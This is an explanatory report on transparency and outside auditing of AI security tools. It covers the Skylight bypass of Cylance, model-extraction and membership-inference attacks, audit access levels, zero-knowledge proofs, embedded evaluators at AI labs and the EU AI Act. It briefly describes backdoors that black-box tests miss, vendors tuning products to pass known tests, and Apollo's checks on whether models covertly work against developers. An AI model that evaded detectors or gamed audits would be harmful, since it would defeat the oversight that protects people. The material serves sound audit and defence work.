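The vendor issued its patch within three days of Skylight's publication, so a learned detector can be changed quickly. But a patch restores less security than a new key does. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the strings that Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to evade detection. It inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no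 public evidence on whether the same weakness existed for malware files.

Defenders should therefore assume, as Kerckhoffs advised, that attackers will learn how a detector works. Because this knowledge can help attackers, defenders should also avoid depending on one model. The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and advised customers to add another layer of detection, for instance at the email server.

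Another difference between AI and other security systems, according to Hall and colleagues, is that publishing what a model optimises can make the model less useful, because people tend to game a measure once they know that it affects important decisions. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in conventional security. They still do not consider this risk a sufficient reason for secrecy, because a description of a model that omits these measures would be seriously incomplete.

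### What outsiders can learn from the data

Removing customers' names from training data may not protect their privacy. Hall and colleagues describe how researchers re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data from Netflix and AOL, and security researchers came to regard anonymisation as unreliable.

A vendor can also leak training data without publishing any. In a membership inference attack, an outsider uses a model's outputs to work out whether its training data included a particular record. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of research up to March 2024, describes experiments by Shokri and colleagues in which explanations computed from the model's internals helped such attacks on tabular data but not on images. Traffic records are usually tabular. If a vendor trained on its customers' traffic, a successful attack might reveal that a particular firm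 was a customer.

Documentation carries a different risk, because attackers can learn from a datasheet which types of device nobody has tested the detector on. But a factory that owns such devices needs to know about the gap before it buys the detector, and an attacker who targets one of them may discover the gap anyway. The vendor can warn affected buyers privately if it knows which ones have the device.

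### What outsiders can learn from the model

Someone with a model's files can search for attacks the model misses without sending any traffic to the firm that runs it. According to Pachl and colleagues, explanation methods make such searches more efficient because attackers can concentrate on the few features that most affect the model's output. Much of this research concerns images, where an attacker can alter each pixel directly, but Carlini and colleagues note that a malware detector's features can be difficult to reverse-engineer. Hiding the feature-extraction code is therefore probably a useful extra defense, although Skylight found features it could manipulate in Cylance's product.

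The danger also depends on how hard a feature is for an attacker to change. A botnet operator can easily move an upload from night to morning. But if the detector counts all the data that a computer sends to unfamiliar servers over a week, an operator who knows this still has to steal less or wait longer. The vendor could therefore publish that rule with less harm than the rule about start time.

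Knowledge of the model can also help an attacker manipulate its explanations. Pachl and colleagues describe attacks that change an explanation while leaving the decision almost the same, and most of them assume the attacker knows the model's parameters. An auditor who relies on explanations therefore needs to check that the model and the explanation software are the versions the vendor approved.

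### What outsiders can learn from scores and explanations

Detailed answers can help outsiders copy a model. Anyone who can query the model can train an imitation on its outputs, much as Trustee trains a surrogate, and explanations add more information to train on. The vendor may then lose its commercial advantage, and attackers can test their methods on the copy in private.

Pachl and colleagues report several measurements of this leakage. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues on handwritten digits, reaching 95% accuracy took 1,000 queries when the model returned only a label, and 10 when it also returned an explanation based on its gradients. Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactual explanations and reached over 90% fidelity with 250 queries. In a third experiment, on small photographs, explanations reduced the number of queries by only 25%.

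The difference between a hundredfold saving and a saving of a quarter suggests that the risk depends heavily on the model and the type of explanation. None of these figures comes from an intrusion detector, so a security vendor would have to measure the leakage from its own product. The survey still argues that explanations are too useful to give up.

Counterfactuals pose the clearest dilemma. They helped people decide correctly in Rajhans's experiment, but a botnet operator who saw the counterfactual for the 02:47 alert would know to upload in the afternoon. Showing counterfactuals on an analyst's screen is fairly safe, because an intruder normally sees only whether a connection goes through, and the copying experiments assume someone who can submit many inputs and read the explanations. But attackers can buy commercial products, so a vendor cannot assume every customer is trustworthy.

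### Graded disclosure

Instead of choosing between secrecy and publication, a vendor can give different people different amounts of information. Hall and colleagues describe a similar practice for newly discovered flaws, which most security researchers prefer to disclose in stages. For explanations, Pachl and colleagues recommend working out what each group needs and using access controls to limit who sees the details. Applied to the 02:47 detector, this might look as follows:

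| Recipient | What the person receives | What the vendor or firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Data records, the model and decision logs, under a confidentiality agreement | Customers' names, unless the audit needs them |
| Analyst | The evidence and main reasons for each alert | The model's parameters and other customers' data |
| Affected employee | The facts behind the decision and a way to dispute it | Exact scores, weights and thresholds |
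| Public | Intended uses, error rates, general limits and the audit's conclusions | Private records and details of unfixed flaws |

Under this arrangement, transparency does not give attackers the detector. Strangers get no explanations they could use to copy the model, and customers' traffic stays private. The employee in Tokyo can still dispute the alert, because she needs the recorded time and the size of the upload, not the model's weights. If she were the attacker, she would learn that the firm had noticed the upload, but she would already have learned that when the firm disconnected her computer.

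Information can still leak under graded disclosure because any auditor or analyst who receives it can lose or sell it. A vendor cannot recall a stolen model file. Keeping the full records on the vendor's premises reduces this risk but makes the auditor's work harder. Graded disclosure also does nothing to stop attackers who learn by trial and error, since they need no documents.

The public has to trust the auditor, because a summary leaves out information that others would need to check the conclusions. Cryptographic proofs that conceal the model may eventually let outsiders verify some claims. A vendor can also call an embarrassing fact a security risk. Buyers can test such a claim by asking what an attacker could do with the information. For example, the false-positive rate on networks like the buyer's would be very useful to the buyer but of little use to an attacker.

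### Coordinated disclosure of flaws

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything at once. Skylight's approach fell between the two. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, reports that Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing. But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Skylight declined to name the game that had supplied the harmless strings, so that Cylance could fix the problem before attackers exploited it.

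Learned detectors make coordinated disclosure harder because retraining may only partly fix a flaw, so attackers may still be able to use a variation of it when the agreed publication delay ends. It may also be unclear whom to tell. The CERT Coordination Center thought Skylight's method would probably reveal similar weaknesses in other vendors' products, so a private report to Cylance alone would have left those vendors uninformed. Hall and colleagues ask whether a researcher who finds a flaw that exposes training data should tell the developer, the data's owner or the people the data describes, since their interests may conflict.

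Researchers also need permission to test AI systems. Hall and colleagues write that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the tests they need to run, and that some researchers have had to remove findings from their work. A vendor can help by publishing a contact address and promising not to sue people who test its product in good faith.

Any delay in disclosure hurts customers, because they cannot add another layer of detection against a flaw they have not heard of. If the researcher and the vendor agree on a publication date at the start, the vendor cannot postpone disclosure indefinitely by asking for more time.

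## How much access does an outside auditor need?

Under graded disclosure, an auditor would receive the vendor's data records, model and decision logs, but a vendor may prefer to give her only a test account. Whether that is enough depends on what she has to establish. With the black-box access a test account provides, she can refute a claim that the detector catches every botnet upload by sending one that it misses. Showing that the detector has no hidden weakness is much harder, even with access to the model's files.

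### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The last column gives examples of these levels for the 02:47 detector.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs | Submit the upload again with a daytime start and compare the scores |
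| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as a few activations | See whether those values change with the start time |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the vendor's servers, but not to copy the parameters | Search the model for small changes that avoid an alert |
| White-box | The whole model | Keep a copy and compare later versions with it |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Find the recording schedule that caused the shortcut |

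A vendor could give an auditor outside-the-box access by opening its records without releasing the model, so this access is not simply a step above white-box access. Casper and colleagues also count technical help from the developer's staff as outside-the-box access. An engineer can quickly tell the auditor which settings the team tried and abandoned, which the auditor might never learn from the files.

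The main objection to black-box tests is that the auditor sees only the system's responses to inputs she thought of. She may never try the input that triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. She also cannot test the parts of a product separately. If the product checks inputs against a list of known bad addresses before passing them to the model, the list may catch all her test attacks while the model contributes nothing. And a vendor who knows the tests in advance can adjust the product to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

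White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. In a neural network, the auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each input, and follow it towards an input that fails. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks just estimate this gradient from many queries. Many intrusion detectors, however, are collections of decision trees, which have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps. An auditor who can read the branches can still look for gaps between them.

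White-box access can also give evidence that a model does *not* rely on something. Suppose an auditor suspects that a language-model agent closes alerts more readily when a senior analyst has commented on them. With black-box access, she can collect examples in which the comment made no difference, but the next alert might be an exception. With white-box access, she can probe the agent's activations for information about the analyst's seniority. If the probe finds none, the agent is less likely to be using that information. Casper and colleagues make this argument about a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. The evidence is not conclusive, because a better probe might have found the information.

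The paper surveys other people's research, mostly on image and language models, and doesn't measure how many more faults auditors find with greater access. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which assesses AI models and benefits from more access. Its authors also concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. The argument is most convincing on outside-the-box access, because no number of queries can reveal how the data was collected.

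### What 299 successful tests prove

Suppose the vendor claims that the detector misses fewer than 1% of botnet uploads. The auditor sends 299 uploads, and the detector flags them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

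For *n* = 299, the bound is 0.00997, or about 1%. A detector that missed 1% or more of such uploads would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the vendor's claim is true also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test, so a pass does not by itself make that probability 95%.

Now suppose the detector ignores any connection with one particular byte count, and one upload in a million has that count. The probability that at least one of the 299 uploads triggers the fault is

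1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The auditor would need to test about three million random uploads for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The vendor's claim could still be true, because the fault adds only one missed upload in a million. But an attacker who knows the byte count can use it every time, and random testing does not measure that risk. Casper and colleagues note more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

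The 1% bound also rests on several assumptions:

- The auditor drew the uploads at random from the kind of attack that the claim covers.
- The results are independent, so one detection does not make the next more likely.
- The vendor did not change the detector during the test.
- The auditor knew which uploads were attacks and recorded every miss.
- She fixed the number of tests in advance and reported all of them.

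Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. If the 299 uploads are 23 variants from each of 13 attack tools, and the detector catches either all of a tool's variants or none, the auditor has only 13 independent results. The upper bound on the share of tools the detector misses is then about 21%. The perfect Heartbleed score that Jacobs and colleagues reproduced had the same weakness, because all the attacks came from one dataset.

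Repeating the test until the detector passes would also invalidate the result. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. An auditor should therefore ask whether the vendor has already hired other auditors.

Even a carefully drawn sample may not represent next year's attacks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that test results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

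### The case for testing from outside

Black-box tests are still useful, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* does not claim otherwise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should accept. Queries produce evidence about the actual system, whereas documents describe what the developer meant to build. The auditor also doesn't need to know how the model works, so she can run the same attacks on a decision tree, a neural network and a rival vendor's product, then compare the results.

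Testing a detector from the outside is easier to repeat than studying its parameters. If a vendor retrains its detector every month, the auditor can send a fresh sample of attacks each time, but may have to restart a detailed study of the parameters. White-box access takes almost no effort for a small vendor with a six-branch decision tree. For a product built on a large language model, it may require specialists, powerful computers and weeks of the developer's time.

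The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv shows what tests of this kind can uncover. Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, and marketed them as able to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In 2022, BBC News reported that independent testers had found the scanners often missed large knives. In November 2024, the commission accused Evolv of making deceptive claims, citing a school where a scanner missed a knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

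Black-box access, which doesn't include the source code, was enough to show that an Evolv scanner missed knives. A tester only had to carry a knife through it, and a single miss disproves a claim that it detects every weapon. The tester would have needed much more access to work out whether the cause was the training data, the sensors or the sensitivity setting.

The other argument for limiting access is that the auditor could leak trade secrets or customers' traffic. Casper and colleagues answer that vendors can reduce this risk without limiting the auditor to black-box tests. The auditor could develop her analysis on a mock model and mock data, then send it to the vendor to run on the real ones. Or she could work at the vendor's offices on its computers, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and face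 legal penalties for misusing what they learn.

These safeguards are not perfect. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might be able to reconstruct a model from certain internal values without receiving its parameters. But they note that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may take more useful knowledge to a competitor than an auditor would.

### An audit of the 02:47 detector

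An audit can combine outside tests that need few resources with limited internal evidence. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that starts by analysing the risks of a particular application. The assessor then sets objectives and criteria for meeting them, and only then examines the measures the developer took. Writing the criteria first matters because it is easy to excuse a result after seeing it.

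Suppose the firm with the Tokyo office hires an auditor to check three claims about its running detector. At the threshold the firm uses, the detector misses fewer than 1% of botnet uploads at any time of day, and it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless connections. The firm can also reconstruct any decision to disconnect a computer. Before she starts, the auditor writes down the following plan:

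| Subject | Evidence | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelling rules and a table of labels by hour of recording | Check the table against raw recordings that she selects | The table is wrong, or part of the day has only one label |
| Model | The version record and permission to query the model in use | Send 628 botnet uploads at night, then another 628 in office hours | More than two misses in either set |
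| Decision | Records of 59 disconnections that she draws at random | Run each stored input through the stored model and compare its start time with another computer's log | Any score she cannot reproduce, or any start time that does not match |
| False alarms | 100,000 harmless connections from the firm's own traffic | Count how many the detector flags | More than 83 false alarms |

The auditor could have tested 299 uploads and allowed no misses. But a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the vendor claims, would fail that test about a quarter of the time. Testing 628 uploads and allowing two misses raises that detector's chance of passing to about 97%, while a detector with a 1% miss rate still has a 5% chance.

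The other limits are set in the same way. At a false-positive rate of exactly one in 1,000, the auditor would expect 100 false alarms and would see 83 or fewer in less than 5% of such tests. If the firm could not reconstruct 5% of its disconnections, a random sample of 59 disconnections would include at least one of these about 95% of the time.

The decision test includes another computer's log because rerunning a stored input cannot reveal a clock error like the one in Tokyo.

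The plan depends on the same sampling assumptions as before. The auditor is unlikely to have 628 unrelated botnet uploads, so her report should list the attack tools she used and restrict its conclusion to them. She also has to confirm that the 100,000 connections are harmless. She can realistically investigate the hundred or so that the detector flags, but not all the others, which may include attacks the detector missed.

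If the detector catches the night-time uploads but misses many in office hours, the auditor can report that the first claim is false without knowing why the detector fails. To find the cause, she would look at the table of recording hours, and perhaps at the model's parameters or a surrogate model of her own. She should generate her own explanations of the detector's decisions, because the vendor's can mislead.

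The auditor's final report should name the model version and the threshold, and list anything the auditor asked to see but was refused. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know what access the auditor had to interpret an audit properly. A finding of no backdoor is weak evidence if the auditor had only a test account.

### Zero-knowledge audits

A vendor may refuse to show anyone its model or data but still be willing to prove something about them. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) uses such proofs in a system called ZKAudit:

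1. The vendor trains a model and publishes commitments to the training data and the parameters. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint, so the vendor cannot later substitute other data or another model without being caught.
2. It publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed parameters.
3. It runs an agreed audit function on the same data and parameters, and publishes the result with a proof that it ran the function honestly.
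4. Anyone can check the proofs later, without a trusted third party.

For the 02:47 detector, the audit function could count the training records by label and hour. Outsiders would learn the counts, which might reveal the start-time shortcut, but they would not see the customers' traffic or the model's parameters. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists checks for copyrighted material and censorship among the audits ZKAudit supports. The models ZKAudit handles include the image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model.

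These proofs verify the computation but cannot show that its inputs were true. If a sensor's clock is nine hours slow, the vendor can commit to the wrong times, train on them correctly and produce a valid proof. The vendor can do the same with wrong labels, or after removing the difficult attacks from the dataset. An auditor still has to compare some of the committed records with their original source.

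According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), such a proof can show that a hidden model has a certain property, like accuracy on a given test dataset. But a dishonest vendor who knew the test data beforehand could train the model on it and then truthfully prove an excellent score. The auditor should therefore choose the test data after the vendor has committed to the model.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model's parameters and attaches a proof to each reply, so an evaluator could check that the model she tested is the one the vendor now serves to customers.

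FlashProve still requires a lot of computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally, rising to about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Earlier systems were far slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one of them, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model.

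The prototype also has technical limits. Infobae reports that the prototype cannot handle more than 1,024 tokens, whereas a security agent may read many thousands while investigating one alert. It keeps the model's parameters secret but not its architecture. It proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling, so a reply from the ordinary version might differ.

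Given these measurements, a vendor could prove a random sample of its agent's replies, provided it did not know in advance which replies the auditor would choose. Proofs for a small intrusion detector should take much less computation because the detector itself does far less, but the measurements do not cover such a detector.

### What outsiders get today

Most people outside an AI company can see only what it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which supplied Worth and colleagues' ten indicators, scores developers of large models on their public disclosures. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had revised the indicators, so some of the fall may reflect harder questions. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index does not cover intrusion detectors, but it matters to firms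 that buy security agents built on these models.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give a few outsiders much more access by accepting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and can follow how its staff train and test models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access".

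Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were more restrictive in private than in public. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

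Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can criticise these redactions publicly but cannot reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

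Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and share reasoned conclusions. METR's work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows the value of this arrangement and its main weakness. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the project was separate from the embedded programme and had begun earlier, but it relied on similar access to internal data and staff.

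With access to more than Anthropic's public report, METR could disagree with the company on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for that judgment.

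Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

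OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments began on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

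This is much more than black-box access, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

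The restrictions on conversations with employees matter because an auditor can request only the documents she knows about. An employee might tell her about an abandoned test or a warning that managers ignored, but is less likely to if a company representative has to join the conversation.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the company that gives them access. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

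Auditors who refuse payment still face some pressure, because a company that allows access voluntarily can refuse it next time. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, stood by their findings. But Reuters reports that they acknowledged weighing the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

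## What transparency do laws and standards require of security systems?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have access because the companies agreed to it, but a law can require transparency without a vendor's agreement. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties of this kind. Most of them apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which usually excludes ordinary intrusion detectors.

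The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer as the organisation that uses it. For the 02:47 detector, the vendor is the provider and the firm with the Tokyo office is the deployer.

### Which security systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under listed EU safety laws, if an outside body must also assess the product. The second applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, employment, biometrics, policing and border control. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

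The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, as the Austrian regulator RTR points out. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this exclusion to a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff, partly because the system operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid.

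The boundary is less clear for systems that monitor the grid itself. The same page classifies a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only adds information to the operator's decision. A vendor could describe many products either way. The examples are based on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), which were still a draft in May, although the Act had required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026.

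Recital 55 exempts only some cybersecurity products. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document, seen by the news outlet Euractiv, in which the Commission expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk. These components fall under the product route, and Inside Privacy's *When is a safety component of radio equipment a high-risk AI system* notes that this route also requires the device to need an outside assessment. The same detection model could therefore be high-risk inside a connected device but not as software on a company's server.

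Whether the list covers a biometric system depends on its task. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a copy of the list, includes remote biometric identification, which works out who someone is, but excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as face recognition that unlocks an employee's laptop. It also includes border systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security risk.

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives draft examples of which policing tools are high-risk. A tool that assesses the authenticity of digital evidence from a phone is high-risk, but one that only recovers deleted data is not. Weapon detection systems also fall outside the policing and biometric categories, so scanners like Evolv's would not be high-risk on those grounds, even though people may rely on them for their safety.

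### What the Act requires for data, models and decisions

| Article | Mainly concerns | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Data | Sound management of training, validation and test data | Nobody directly |
| 11 | Data and model | Technical documentation before sale | Authorities and assessment bodies |
| 12 | Decision | Automatic logging | Whoever holds or may inspect the logs |
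| 13 | Model | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output | Deployers |
| 15 | Model | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Deployers, through the instructions |
| 86 | Decision | An explanation on request | Affected people |

The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, covers much of what an auditor would want to know about a dataset. Providers must address the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions about what it measures, and any gaps that prevent compliance. They must also take account of the geographical and contextual setting in which people will use the system. If the 02:47 detector were high-risk, its vendor would have to consider whether recordings from one time zone were suitable for Tokyo.

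The binding text of Article 10 requires the data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". This is more realistic than the Commission's summary, which says the data must be "free of errors", since researchers were still finding errors in CIC-IDS-2017 years after its release. For a high-risk system that does not learn from data, such as a set of hand-written rules, the duties cover only the test data.

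Article 10 does not give anyone a right to see the data. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices, signed test reports and datasheets on the training data. Customers and the public have no general right to see this documentation.

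The Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, Article 12 does not list the fields a log must contain, so a log without the model version or the threshold might comply even though nobody could use it to reconstruct a particular score.

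The Commission's *Article 13* requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. But four of the seven items about the system's characteristics and performance apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". These include details of the training data and the system's ability to explain its output. Article 13 does not ban opaque models or require providers to compare them with readable ones.

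Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and to resist attackers who poison its training data or craft inputs to fool it. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 recorded botnet uploads, but only 40 after the botnet's operators move the uploads to the afternoon. The instructions should include both figures, because the first alone would mislead a deployer and the change in timing is a foreseeable circumstance that lowers accuracy. The Act sets no minimum for either figure.

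When a security agent is built on a language model, the company that made the model has separate duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. An auditor might learn from a summary that a model was trained on public code, but probably not whether a particular vulnerable program was included.

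### The right to an explanation

The Commission's *Article 86* gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and EU or national law can add further exceptions.

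Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result. A deployer could give this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, without publishing the model.

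An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it applies only to high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right. It could still matter when a person makes the final decision based on an AI system's output, since the GDPR provision covers decisions made solely by automated means.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to use an explanation to challenge a decision. For the employee in Tokyo, that would mean being told the recorded time of the upload.

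### Case one: a company's intrusion detector

The vendor sells the 02:47 detector as standalone software that monitors network traffic and warns analysts. It is not part of a regulated product. Even if an electricity company buys it, it does not count as a safety component, because it is solely for cybersecurity. It is therefore not high-risk, and Articles 10 to 15 and 86 do not apply, so the firm's auditor has to obtain the recording schedule, version record and decision logs through the contract.

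The answer may change if the vendor sells a version that scores each employee's behaviour to find likely data thieves. Annex III lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Providers can normally claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. If the vendor never intended this use and the firm adopts it anyway, Article 25 can make the firm the provider, which would then be responsible for documenting training data it has never seen.

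Other laws still apply to the ordinary detector. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers intrusion detection products, but it mainly concerns the product's own security, not how many attacks it catches. The GDPR might require an explanation if software alone made a significant decision about an employee. Cutting off her computer for an hour probably would not count as significant, but automatically suspending her from work might.

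### Case two: a police face-recognition system

The EU AI Act largely bans remote biometric identification in real time, in publicly accessible spaces, for law enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only when all four of these conditions are met. If police take a face from an old burglary video and search for it in a database of photographs, the search is not in real time, so the ban does not apply. The system is still high-risk, because remote biometric identification is the first use listed in Annex III.

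All the duties in the table would apply. The vendor would need data suited to the people whom the police search for, and, where appropriate, would have to report performance for particular groups. Article 12 is also more specific here than for other systems. The log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

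An auditor could use this log to check the system's matches, but not the matches it missed. If police run 1,000 searches and 40 produce a match, the minimum log contains the images for only those 40. Without the other 960 images, the auditor cannot rerun those searches to find suspects who were in the database but whom the system failed to recognise. The minimum log also omits the similarity score, the threshold and the model version.

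Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally requires two qualified people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing where it would be disproportionate. A person arrested after a match could ask for an explanation under Article 86, unless an exception applies. A useful explanation would identify the image, disclose that software had suggested the match, and describe the other evidence.

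The public would learn much less than officials, because Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests. If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises. Inspectors with security clearance can still demand access, so Article 78 restricts publication more than official scrutiny.

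### When the duties apply

Providers were due to meet the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Both dates still stood when Legal 500 reviewed the law on 20 November 2026. Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, but notes that the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

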